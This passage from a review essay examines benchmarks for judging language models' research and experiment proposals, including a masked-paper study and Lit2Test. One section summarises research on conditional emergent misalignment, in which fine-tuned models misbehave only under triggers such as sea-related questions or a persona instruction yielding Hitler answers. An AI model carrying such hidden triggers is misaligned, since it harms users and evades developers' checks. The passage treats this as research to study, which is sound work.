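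However, it is not a test of reading full papers, because the models wrote their summaries before they had a question, and the three headings leave no obvious place for results or experimental conditions.

The last row matters most for experiments like the contract test, which starts from two conflicting results. The models rarely proposed such experiments when given abstracts, and did so no more often when given summaries. Nobody counted how many of the 1,000 sets contained a conflict, so the models may have missed many conflicts or very few.

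### Close to the papers without using their findings

An idea can share a paper's subject, vocabulary and methods without taking account of what the paper found or left unexplained. So models may be ignoring the papers' findings and open questions even though their ideas are closer to those papers than human follow-ups are.

A bridge such as "Combine reasoning-first prompting with automatic misquotation checks, for both medicine leaflets and contracts" would lie near the centre of the three invented papers, but it could stay the same even if their results were reversed.

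A model can combine two methods with only a description of each, but to explain why two results disagree, it needs the results and the conditions under which each team obtained them. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that most ideas keep the question and change the method.

Embedding distance is useful for comparing large groups of texts in the same format. It can show that one group covers a wider range of subjects and approaches than another, or that ideas change when the papers do, as the comparison of diversity within and across literature sets did. It can't identify which finding an idea depends on. It is also a poor guide to the direction of a result, because "reasoning first lowered accuracy" and "reasoning first raised accuracy" differ by only one word.

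Ideas further from earlier work are not always better. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* that a vague idea can be far from all earlier work, while a useful extension stays close to it.

The results also depend on which earlier papers are used for comparison. *IdeaTaste* found that model proposals repeated earlier literature less than human papers did. This is compatible with Tang and Yang's seemingly opposite result, because a researcher can borrow heavily from the wider literature and still write a paper that is far from any particular five papers. Tang and Yang measured distance from five papers, whereas *IdeaTaste* had agents search for overlap across a large collection for each research area, with more than 30,000 papers in the case of automated research.

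### Later research as the standard

Researchers can also check whether anyone went on to do what a model proposed, instead of measuring distances. Li and colleagues made this a forecasting test by dividing machine-learning papers into 52 topics and setting twelve monthly cutoffs, which gives 624 cases. In each case, a model received papers from before the cutoff and proposed five ideas. These were compared with all the papers on the topic that researchers posted over roughly the next four months, 313 on average.

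For every idea, an embedding search found the ten most similar later papers. GPT-4.1-mini then gave each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for whether it addressed the same problem (P), used the same method (M), and carried out what was specific about the idea (S). A match required P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2. Each paper could match only one idea per case.

Li and colleagues tried several ways of presenting the earlier literature. Giving the models up to 20 recent abstracts produced the fewest cases with a match, while a single paragraph that summarised up to 60 papers without describing any individually produced the most. GPT-4.1-mini also rated a sample of ideas from three of the four models for *generality*, from 0 (precise) to 12 (broad), without seeing any later papers.

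| Model | Cases with a match, abstracts | Cases with a match, summary | Generality, abstracts | Generality, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7% | 75.6% | 1.08 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 94.9% | 3.87 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 95.4% | 3.48 | 6.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 53.2% | not rated | not rated |

The generality scores suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 matched follow-up work 95% of the time because its ideas were broad. Ideas written from the summary were broader, and broad ideas matched more often, with a match rate of 40.6% in the broadest group and 20.5% in the most precise. Li and colleagues caution that they can't say how much of the difference between models comes from breadth, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote too few ideas of similar generality to compare.

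The results also depend heavily on how strict the matching rule is. When Li and colleagues required the top score for specificity, Qwen3.5-9B's result fell from 53.2% to 5.0%. People also find such matches hard to judge. In an earlier version of the study, eight annotators agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on whether a paper had carried out an idea (a kappa of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement).

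This is a serious flaw for follow-up experiments. The proposal "Test reasoning first on more models and datasets" would very probably match some paper within four months, but the contract experiment would match only if a team ran something very close to it.

A match also doesn't show that the model used the papers, and Li and colleagues did not include a no-literature baseline. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* has a comparison close to one, in which each proposal is scored by its similarity to the best-matching later paper. Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 with only a research question, 63.0 with the question and up to five papers, and 51.3 with only the papers, so the papers added almost nothing once the model had the question. However, the question came from a later published paper, so it already contained much of what the researchers behind that paper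 had worked out from the literature.

The same group then trained the model on proposals reconstructed from published papers, with reasoning that cites the earlier work, and its score rose to 69.7. To test whether the trained model relied on the papers it was given, they removed all papers of one type from its input and had it write a new proposal. Its score fell by 6.6 points without the background papers and by 6.1 without the benchmark papers. The attribution scores in the previous section do not involve this kind of test.

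This suggests that training taught the model to use its sources, but the model may also do worse because it has fewer papers than it saw in training. Removing the background papers took away almost four of the five on average, while removing the benchmark papers took away only one or two. If the content of the papers were responsible, the losses would probably differ more. Replacing the removed papers with unrelated ones would help separate the two explanations.

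Forecasting tests are also vulnerable to memorisation. *HindSight* (2026) tests whether Llama-3.3-70B can anticipate papers published after June 2023, but the model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, so its training data could include papers from the first six months of the test period. The paper mistakenly describes this overlap as a safety margin.

### Good ideas that nobody pursued

The main objection to using later research as the standard is that researchers' actual choices are not the only good ones. What they publish also depends on funding, equipment, fashion and what reviewers will accept, and experiments that find nothing often go unpublished. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals* acknowledges that its score favours mainstream, incremental work and can be low for a strong proposal that nobody carried out. Its one-year horizon would also be too short for fields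 such as biology or mathematics.

The objection is even stronger when only one paper counts as the right answer. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) gives a model the predecessors of a single conference paper and checks whether any of the model's ten ideas matches that paper. It calls the score a conservative estimate, since an idea that doesn't match the paper may still be a valid direction. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting any later paper on the topic, but that makes it easier for broad ideas to count as matches.

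One argument for comparing model ideas with follow-up work is that researchers who commit months to a question usually have some reason to think it worth answering, and their choices don't depend on how persuasively a model writes. Training towards later research also doesn't seem to produce bad proposals. Graduate students compared 60 proposals from the trained Qwen2.5-14B with proposals derived from published papers, and each side won 25 times, with 10 ties.

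A match with later work is therefore some evidence in an idea's favor when the idea is specific and the model could not have read the paper. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence against an idea. If no team ever shortened paper B's contracts, the cause of the eight-point loss would still be unknown, and the experiment would still be a good way to find it.

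## Predicting the missing experiments of published papers

Most papers already contain follow-up experiments. After a first result, the researchers run controls, ablations and extensions to check that it is real and see how far it holds. If a model sees only the first result, we can compare the follow-ups it proposes with the paper's remaining experiments, called *held-out experiments*. These are a narrower target than everything other teams publish over the next few months, so a vague proposal is less likely to match one by luck.

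In July 2026, two researchers tested whether seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI could predict the missing experiments of four AI safety papers. Their masked-paper study is small, but it shows in detail which experiments the models proposed and which they never did.

### One finding left in each paper

The four papers, with the number of hidden experiments in each, were:

- *Model Spec Midtraining*, on training a model with documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it (8)
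- *Prefill Awareness*, on whether models notice that someone else has written part of their answer (12)
- *Alignment Pretraining*, on how the text a model first learns from affects its later alignment (9)
- a paper by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, on models that behave badly only when a question resembles their harmful training data (7)

The procedure had four steps.

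1. Claude Opus 4.8 read each paper and listed its experimental claims. It labelled them as primary (the headline finding), supporting (controls, ablations and extensions) or exploratory (tests of why the effect happens).
2. Opus removed every claim except the primary one, and rewrote the abstract, introduction and appendix so that they no longer mentioned the others.
3. The model under test read what remained and proposed between 4 and 64 experiments. For each one, it had to name a manipulation (what to change), a measurement, and what the result would establish.
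4. Opus compared the proposals with the hidden experiments. A match required the same manipulation and a comparable measurement, but the predicted result made no difference.

Suppose the invented paper B had included the single-page contract experiment and someone had hidden that experiment. A proposal to cut the same contracts to one page would match it, even if the proposal included a prediction that the loss would grow. A proposal to "study the effect of document type and length" would not match, because it shares only the experiment's theme.

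### Claims recovered at k

The score, *claims recovered at k*, is the number of different hidden experiments that a model matches with k proposals.

For example, suppose paper B has four hidden experiments: single-page contracts, a larger model, a shorter reasoning instruction and a comparison with human readers. A language model proposes four experiments. Two match the single-page experiment, one matches the larger-model experiment and one matches nothing. The language model has recovered two claims at k = 4, because the second match for the same experiment doesn't count. In another run it recovers only the larger-model experiment, so its average over the two runs is 1.5.

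If a second model recovers only the comparison with human readers, the *union* across the two models is three of the four hidden experiments. The union includes every experiment that any model found in any run.

The researchers ran each request four times. With seven models and 64 proposals per run, a union can draw on 1,792 proposals, so it has many more chances to recover a claim than any one model does. The table gives the average number of claims recovered at k = 64.

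| Model | Model spec midtraining (of 8) | Prefill awareness (of 12) | Alignment pretraining (of 9) | Conditional misalignment (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
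| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Union | 8 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

The combined predictions covered all eight hidden experiments in one paper and two of seven in another. The researchers concluded that papers differ more than models do, because the share of claims recovered had a standard deviation of 0.158 across papers and 0.112 across models.

That conclusion depends heavily on one paper, conditional misalignment. Averaged over the seven models, the share recovered was 22% for that paper and 54%, 52% and 45% for the first three papers. Those three hardly differ from each other, but the models' average shares on them still range from 37% for Haiku 4.5 to 68% for GPT-5.5.

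Smaller differences between models may be due to chance. Repeating the same request typically changed the count by 0.6 to 0.8 claims, and Sonnet 4.6's lead over the more capable Fable 5 was only 0.5 to 1.0 claims on each paper. More proposals did not always help. On conditional misalignment, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.8 claims with 16 proposals and 1.2 with 64.

A team that could run only a few experiments would get much less from these models. With four proposals, no model recovered more than 3.2 claims on average for any paper. Exploratory claims were also hard to recover. Of the eight in the four papers, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each recovered about four with 64 proposals, Fable two and Opus one.

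### The idea that no model had

The hardest paper is about *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the original example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the harmful data with plenty of harmless data.

Dubiński and colleagues found that this can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and no other dish did. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when the same questions mentioned fish or the sea, some of its answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of those to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip". The seven models were given this finding.

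They recovered two of the hidden experiments. One varied the ratio of harmful to harmless data, and the other tested whether further safety training would remove the trigger. Both are obvious follow-ups, and the masked paper already reported results for three ratios.

The other five concern *inoculation prompting*, another remedy for emergent misalignment. A developer gives the harmful training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" for insecure code. The model learns to write insecure code when it has that instruction, and training has less effect on its behaviour when the instruction is absent. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

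Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy can also hide the problem. Models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training instruction, the inoculated models nearly always gave his name. They often did so even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

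None of the seven models proposed testing inoculation prompting. Doing so would have required recognizing that the recipe experiment tested one remedy, recalling that others exist, and considering whether they share the flaw. The masked text no longer mentioned the other remedies, so the idea had to come from earlier papers in the model's training data.

Some of the models may not have been trained on those papers. Dubiński and colleagues build on inoculation prompting work that appeared in late 2025, after Sonnet 4.6's knowledge cutoff of May 2025. Opus 4.8's cutoff is apparently January 2026, so this explanation is less likely for that model.

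The researchers may also have discouraged the idea by telling the models to base their proposals on the paper's actual models, datasets and methods, and to predict what its authors had most likely done. They acknowledge that these instructions might favour extensions within the scope of the original experiment.

The score of two out of seven also makes the failure look broader than it was, because all five missed claims came from one idea, inoculation prompting. If Opus had listed that work as a single claim, the models' combined score would have been two out of three. Models differ in how finely they divide papers into claims, and GPT-5.5 listed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many as Opus for the same papers.

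### Good proposals that scored nothing

Several proposals for the recipe paper matched none of the missing experiments but were worth considering. GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the data so that fish recipes were safe and the others were poisonous, while keeping the share of harmful recipes the same. If the trigger is whatever marks the harmful examples, questions about fishing trips should no longer trigger bad behaviour, and questions about other food might. If questions about fishing trips still triggered it, that explanation would be wrong.

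Opus proposed questions progressively further from the training data, starting with the exact words in the recipes, then close associations, broader categories and unrelated subjects. This would show whether the bad behaviour depends on particular words or fades gradually as the meaning changes.

Both proposals are grounded, since they depend on how the harmful and harmless recipes differed. The successful proposal to add safety training is more generic, because a researcher could suggest it for almost any paper on harmful fine-tuning. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts the researchers' choices, which a model can do without relying much on the paper.

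### What a hint changed

The researchers then added one of the claims about inoculation prompting to the masked paper and asked GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to propose the remaining experiments. They did 35 more runs, each with 16 to 64 proposals.

The hint helped a little. All three models proposed the Hitler experiment in about one run in four. Only Fable proposed another of the hidden experiments, in which the training examples requested insecure code for teaching purposes. With 64 proposals, Fable exceeded the earlier limit of two claims in three of its four runs.

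No model predicted the last two experiments in any of the 35 runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on its own answers in one and included written reasoning in the training data in the other. They ran these experiments because Anthropic had used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model usually reasons before answering and learns from its own answers. When the training instruction was present, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

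A hint can help diagnose why a model failed, but this one revealed only one result about inoculation prompting and didn't explain how developers use the method. The models could have understood the hint perfectly and still had no particular reason to propose the last two experiments.

### Matches from memory and from general knowledge

The researchers also checked whether the models were recalling the hidden experiments. They showed each model the masked paper and asked whether it recognised the paper or remembered what was missing. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both reported knowing *Alignment Pretraining*, so the researchers left both models out of the union for that paper.

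A critic building a similar benchmark pointed out that this was almost certainly a false alarm. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper, and Sonnet's knowledge cutoff was even earlier. Fable, a newer model, had reported no memory of the paper.

The researchers accepted the correction and tried another check, asking the models to name each paper's authors from its title. None named any of *Alignment Pretraining*'s six authors. Opus, Fable and GPT-5.5 named four of the conditional misalignment paper's five authors but missed Dubiński, the first author. The other four had worked on emergent misalignment before, so the models probably guessed them from the subject.

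Both sides agreed that memorisation probably didn't explain the results. The critic suggested checking this more directly by asking a model for everything it remembers about a paper and comparing its answer with the guesses of an older model that cannot have seen the paper. The critic was more concerned about the small number of papers and runs, and thought a better setup might have improved the models' predictions.

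Some matches may still have come from the model's general knowledge instead of the paper. Safety researchers often vary the amount of training data or test a second model, and some of the hidden experiments did the same. The masked-paper study did not include a baseline in which the model predicted experiments without any literature, so the number of such matches is unknown.

One task in *AAAR-1.0*, the 2024 collection of research tests, also asked models to predict a paper's experiments. Lou and colleagues varied how much of the paper the models could read first, from about 100 tokens to 10,000. The models' lists matched the real experiments better as the excerpt grew, up to about 8,000 tokens. More text therefore helped those older models, though perhaps only by making it clearer what the paper was about.

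### Planning an experiment and choosing its materials

An experiment also needs suitable data, methods to compare against and a way to measure success. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored these choices separately in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* Their benchmark, SCOPE, contains 300 machine-learning papers with popular code, chosen from more than 5,200. A model receives a paper's research questions, related work and method, and must write the full experimental plan.

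GPT-5.2 gave each plan six scores from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the paper's own design. Three were for planning (main experiments, ablations and further analyses) and three were for configuration (datasets, baselines and metrics). A *baseline* here is an existing method that the new one has to beat. A part of the plan scored zero if it included an invented dataset or baseline, used a metric that didn't fit the task, or broke a stated constraint.

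Seven models from 2025 averaged about 15 points out of 30. The best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 18.62. Planning and configuration were each scored out of 15, and planning scores were on average 2.78 points higher. No model averaged above 3 out of 5 for datasets, baselines or metrics.

Liu and colleagues conclude that configuration is the main bottleneck, but the benchmark itself may account for part of the gap. Its input divides the method into named modules, so a model can plan ablations by going down the list. The input doesn't list candidate datasets, and several may suit the same question. The judge scores the plan against the paper's own choice, so a model can lose points for picking a different but suitable dataset.

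Web search did not significantly change the total score for five of the seven models, although they could look up anything except the original paper and its method. GPT-5.2 did worse with search, gaining about half a point for configuration but losing almost two for planning. DeepSeek-V3.2's total barely changed, but the share of its scores set to zero rose from 7.67% to 14%.

Liu and colleagues suspected that reading search results while planning had disrupted the models' reasoning, so they designed a procedure, OptED, to separate the reading from the planning.

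1. In the first stage, the model searches for datasets and baselines and chooses between them.
2. The second stage starts with a fresh context that contains those choices, and the model plans the experiments around them.
3. In the third stage, the model assembles the final plan.

In the first two stages, the model works in small steps with search and editing tools and must record a reason for each change. It also receives written rules, such as changing only one thing per ablation, and a checklist to go through at the end.

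| Model | Without search | With search | With OptED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.22 | 16.77 | 20.47 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.62 | 18.38 | 19.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.92 | 13.76 | 17.98 |
| Grok-4 | 12.55 | 13.12 | 16.79 |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.05 | 12.88 | 14.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.65 | 12.66 | 14.42 |

All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did better with OptED than with ordinary search. For GPT-5.2, separating the stages raised the score from 16.77 to 18.51, working in small steps raised it to 20.31, and the rules and checklist added only 0.16. The gain from separating the stages supports the idea that search had interfered with planning. The gain from small steps may come partly from the extra work the model does on each plan.

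OptED did not close the gap between planning and configuration. GPT-5.2 still scored 12.43 for planning and 8.04 for configuration. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, so it scored its own plans, though against a written rubric.

### Is a published paper a fair answer key?

The objection to using later research as the standard also applies to the experiments within a single paper. For example, the critic of the masked-paper study considered using the study of emotion-related representations in language models in a benchmark, but found that the researchers could have justified many different next steps, which made a model's proposals hard to grade.

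*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a good design can differ from the one in the published paper. It contains 1,500 tasks built from 807 papers on language processing. Each task describes a study and names one component, and the model has to design an ablation for that component. Experts scored the designs from 1 to 5 before seeing the ablation in the paper, so that they would not mark down a reasonable alternative.

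Two other experts also wrote designs for 20 of the tasks. The evaluators, who did not know where any design came from, gave the experts' designs an average of 4.80, compared with 4.77 for the published ablations. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11. Each of the five best models got the lowest of its three component scores for faithfulness, which measures whether a design agrees with the study it is meant to extend. Some designs contradicted the baseline in the description, for example, so the models did not always use the details they were given, even when told which component to target.

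The main reply to the objection is that some controls are necessary whoever designs the study. Anyone who claims that insecure code causes emergent misalignment has to train a comparison model on secure code, and anyone who claims that length caused paper B's eight-point loss has to vary the length of the same contracts. If a language model's plan leaves out a control like these, the plan has a real gap that the researchers' personal preferences don't explain.

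Ablations are often of this kind. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) tested how well published ablations work as an answer key. In one task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and predicts its ablations. In a later revision, they checked 105 proposals from GPT-5.4. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the paper, and only seven of the other 47 (15%) were valuable. For this model and this kind of experiment, the answer key therefore contained most of the good proposals.

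The answer key in *AAAR-1.0*, which covered a paper's key experiments in general rather than only its ablations, missed more. The study's experts judged up to 36% of a model's unmatched proposals necessary. The two studies used different papers, models and standards, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, an answer key should be more complete for ablations, because a method has a limited number of parts to remove or change, while a whole research plan can go in many directions.

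Even for ablations, a model should not need a perfect score to count as good at the task, because competent people also disagreed with the published choices fairly often. On ten of the *AblationBench* tasks, human participants reached an F1 score of 0.65 and the best model reached 0.42. F1 combines the share of proposals that match the paper's ablations with the share of the paper's ablations that the proposals cover, and its maximum is 1.

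Papers also leave out experiments they need, and reviewers' requests can identify some of them. A second task in *AblationBench* uses conference submissions whose reviewers asked for missing ablations, with those requests as the answer key. Abramovich and Chechik checked 50 of these papers and found that for 41, the authors accepted the suggestion and added the ablation in their reply or a later version. A model that proposed the same ablation would have received no credit if the answer key had been the original submission. Across the two tasks, the best system found 45% of the ablations on average.

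The critic's own benchmark was meant to focus on follow-ups needed to test a paper's core claim. That rule would probably exclude the inoculation prompting experiments from the recipe paper's answer key, because the paper's finding holds whether or not another remedy has the same flaw. The test would be fairer, but it could no longer reward a model for the idea that all seven missed. Benchmarks that score proposals without an answer key are better suited to such ideas.

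## Writing a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong

Lit2Test, the benchmark from *What Proves You Wrong*, has no answer key, so Wang and colleagues compare proposals with each other. Every proposal must state in advance which result would count against its hypothesis, which lets a judge check whether the experiment could test that hypothesis.

The study used 800 recent machine-learning papers, sorted into 200 groups of four. The papers in each group share a topic and leave open a question that a small experiment could answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote one proposal per group.

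The prompt gave the models each paper's title and abstract, a limitation its reviewers had noted, and the open question. Because the models did not have to find the question themselves, Lit2Test mostly measures the last of the four steps from papers to an experiment, which is turning a question into a test.

### One open question in six fields

Li, Verga and colleagues (2024), in *ALR²*, trained a model to answer questions about long documents by copying out the relevant sentences before reasoning over them. When they only told the model to do this, without training it, 61.1% of the sentences it produced were not in the document. Training cut that to 0.29%. On questions that need facts from several places, the trained model got 76.7% right, compared with 68.3% for the same model trained on the same data to answer directly.

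*ChatQA 2* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2024) instead used a separate search program to pick passages for the model to read. Accuracy rose as the combined length of the passages grew from 3,000 to 24,000 tokens. On texts of more than 100,000 tokens, the paper's larger model scored 64.55 with 30 passages and 64.29 with the whole text.

The two papers' results are compatible, although Wang and colleagues describe them as disagreeing. Neither team tried the other's method. Whether retrieving and then reasoning helps more than additional retrieval alone is still an open question, because neither paper compares the two.

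The winning proposal in one comparison on this group was to give both methods the same amount of retrieved text and track unsupported claims as that amount grew. It also specified which result would reject its hypothesis. The last column below adds invented details to that outline.

| Field | What it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literature gap | Brainstorming from the topic alone | *ALR²* has no comparison with supplying more passages, and *ChatQA 2* has no step for copying out facts |
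| Hypothesis | A direction without a claim, such as "explore retrieval and reasoning" | With the same passages, a model that copies out the facts first makes fewer unsupported claims, because it can search and reason separately |
| Minimal test | A large research programme where a small experiment would do | Train two copies of a small open model on the same questions, one to answer directly and one to copy out facts first, and give both 5, 10 and 20 passages |
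| Decisive metric | A convenient average that could improve for many reasons | The share of claims in the answers that no supplied passage supports |
| Supporting result | Deciding afterwards what counts as success | Copying out facts first lowers this share, even with 20 passages |
| Falsifying result | A hypothesis that survives every outcome | With 20 passages, both copies make unsupported claims equally often |

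The prompt also limited this group to public data, open-weight models, and at most eight days of computing on one A100 chip, and it required one baseline from the four papers and one from outside them. The invented test would still need the outside baseline. The losing proposal exceeded the computing budget and did not specify a result that would contradict it.

Wang and colleagues accept a falsifying result that gives a direction but no number, provided that the comparison, the metric and the contradicting observation are clear. This leaves some room for argument, since a phrase like "equally often" doesn't define how small a difference would count as equal.

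A proposal can fill in all six fields and still be flawed. The contract experiment fills them in, but either shorter text or less searching could explain a result that supported its hypothesis.

Another flaw is a test that only checks a definition. For example, a team could measure whether the *ALR²* model copies sentences accurately, but the model was trained to do that, so the team would learn little about its answers. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes IdeaSpark, a system for generating research ideas that guards against this flaw. If a proposal explains why a method works, it must include a *negative control*, a change that should remove the benefit if the explanation is right. The benefit must be measurable in the final task.

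One IdeaSpark proposal is a training method that gives extra credit to the decisive parts of a model's reasoning. Its control shuffles the labels that mark those parts, so the same amount of credit goes to random text. If accuracy on long texts does not drop when the labels are shuffled, the method may still work, but not for the proposed reason.

### Judging each pair in both orders

Each group had four proposals, which made six pairs per group and 1,200 across the benchmark. For each pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written none of the proposals, read the group's materials and the two anonymous proposals, then chose a winner or declared a tie. It was instructed to favour grounded proposals with small, decisive tests and to penalise generic ones that would fit many unrelated groups of papers.

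Gemini judged every pair of proposals twice, with the order reversed the second time. It chose the same winner both times in 950 pairs. The other 250 are *order-sensitive*, meaning that the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie. In one such pair, one proposal had the smaller test and the other was better grounded, and Gemini's choice depended on which came first.

About 21% of the pairs were order-sensitive. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, from November 2026, reports that reversing the order changed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Those judges compared summaries and could not declare a tie, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

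| Pair, higher-ranked model first | Higher-ranked model won | Lower-ranked model won | Order-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 38 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 154 | 7 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 | 143 | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 166 | 11 | 23 |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 | 46 | 61 |

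Wang and colleagues turned these results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *s*. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

GPT-5.2 has a strength of 1.26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 0.74, so GPT-5.2 should win about 63% of the time. That matches its record of 126 out of 200 if each order-sensitive pair counts as half a win. The paper says the strengths are based only on the 950 stable pairs, but GPT-5.2 won 70% of its stable pairs against Sonnet. The ranking is the same under either method.

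The researchers checked how much the ranking depended on the particular pairs by drawing 10,000 random samples of 1,200 pairs, with repeats allowed. Every sample gave the same ranking. They then drew another 10,000 samples of whole groups of papers, which is a fairer check because the six pairs in a group share the same four proposals, and the ranking was again the same every time. These checks can't detect a bias in the judge, since a judge that favoured GPT-5.2's style would favour it in every sample.

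The gap between the top two models and the bottom two is more secure than the order within each tier. If every order-sensitive pair went to the lower-ranked model, Sonnet would overtake GPT-5.2 by 110 to 90 and DeepSeek would overtake GLM-5 by 107 to 93, but the two tiers would remain.

A second judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, produced the same ranking. It agreed with 86.1% of Gemini's individual verdicts on the stable pairs.

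Three senior computer-science undergraduates also judged 90 of the pairs. Gemini's judgment was stable on 60 of these, and a majority of the students preferred one proposal in 39 of the 60. That majority agreed with Gemini in 34 of the 39 pairs (87.2%). This agreement is good, but the figure excludes the 21 stable pairs on which the students reached no clear decision. The students also agreed only modestly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their votes clearly separated the two tiers but barely separated the models within each tier.

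### Small tests and well-chosen measurements

To show which qualities decided the comparisons, Gemini scored the same 90 pairs on grounding, the specificity of the hypothesis, how small and feasible the test was, the decisive metric, and falsifiability. It judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 180 judgments.

The proposals differed most clearly in the size and feasibility of their tests, but Wang and colleagues say the choice of metric mattered too. In one pair, both proposals had nearly the same hypothesis. One would have measured an overall score that could rise for many reasons, while the other would have measured something specific to the proposed mechanism. Gemini preferred the second proposal in both presentation orders, as did most of the students.

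One proposal was judged better on falsifiability in only 33 of the 180 judgments, and falsifiability alone decided just one judgment. The students' falsifiability scores did not differ at all between winning and losing proposals. This is probably because the prompt required a falsifying result and software rejected any answer without all six fields, so nearly every proposal included an acceptable falsifying result.

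Models may need little help to describe a result that would prove their hypothesis wrong. In *NOVA-Test*, ideas from a single request had an average falsifiability score of 4.46, and a procedure with an explicit planning step for falsification raised it to 4.79. Technical specificity improved much more, from 3.21 to 4.54.

Naming a result that would refute a hypothesis is also easier than choosing a test that might produce it. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, participants were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and had to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers rising by two" can test 8, 10, 12 and many similar triples without learning that the rule is "rising numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake at once.

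*Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses this task to measure confirmation bias in language models by counting how often they test triples that don't fit their current guess. It notes that a triple that fits the guess can sometimes refute it, if the real rule is narrower. So an experiment needs a realistic chance of contradicting the hypothesis, even if it doesn't look like an attempt to refute it. Writing down a result that would falsify the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the experiment has a realistic chance of producing it.

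### Damaging one field at a time

The ranking would mean little if Gemini rewarded fluent writing and ignored the content of the fields. To check this, Wang and colleagues took 20 proposals and separately damaged the literature gap, the decisive metric and the falsifying result, leaving the other fields unchanged each time. Gemini then compared each damaged version with the original, with the pair presented in both orders.

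The damage was obvious in the first version of this control and resembled a natural mistake in the second. In the second version, Gemini also compared each original with a harmless rewording of the same field, and it declared a tie every time. The *adjusted preference* is the share of comparisons that the original won against the damaged version, minus the share it won against the rewording.

| Damaged field | Obvious damage: original won | Obvious damage: drop in that field's score (0 to 4 scale) | Subtle damage: adjusted preference |
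|---|---|---|---|
| Literature gap | 40 of 40 | 1.73 | 0.55 |
| Decisive metric | 40 of 40 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| Falsifying result | 40 of 40 | 1.95 | 0.54 |

Gemini's judgments therefore depended on the content, but it often missed subtle damage. When the literature gap contained a plausible mistake, Gemini failed to prefer the original in almost half of the comparisons. A misreading of a paper is this kind of mistake, so a high grounding score is only moderate evidence that a proposal describes the papers correctly.

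Obvious damage to one field barely changed the scores for the others. This shows Gemini could judge the qualities separately, but it also means a proposal can misdescribe the literature and still get full credit for its test and metric.

The subtle version of the control also has weaknesses. Eight of the 20 cases needed replacement edits because the first attempts looked unnatural, and two validators agreed only 65.6% of the time on which field an edit had damaged. *Tampered ML* (October 2026) adds a human check to a similar test. People compare a published experiment with a version that contains a planted flaw, such as data leakage, and judge whether the flaw is real and serious. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on artificial flaws. It contains 1,099 real proposals with labels based on reviewers' assessments.

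### Easier to check, but no better

Another control compared proposals that included a falsifying result with otherwise identical ones that didn't. Gemini showed no systematic preference for the complete version, so it penalised a bad falsifying result heavily but a missing one hardly at all. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps a reader can infer a missing falsifying result from the supporting one, whereas a bad one contradicts the rest of the proposal.

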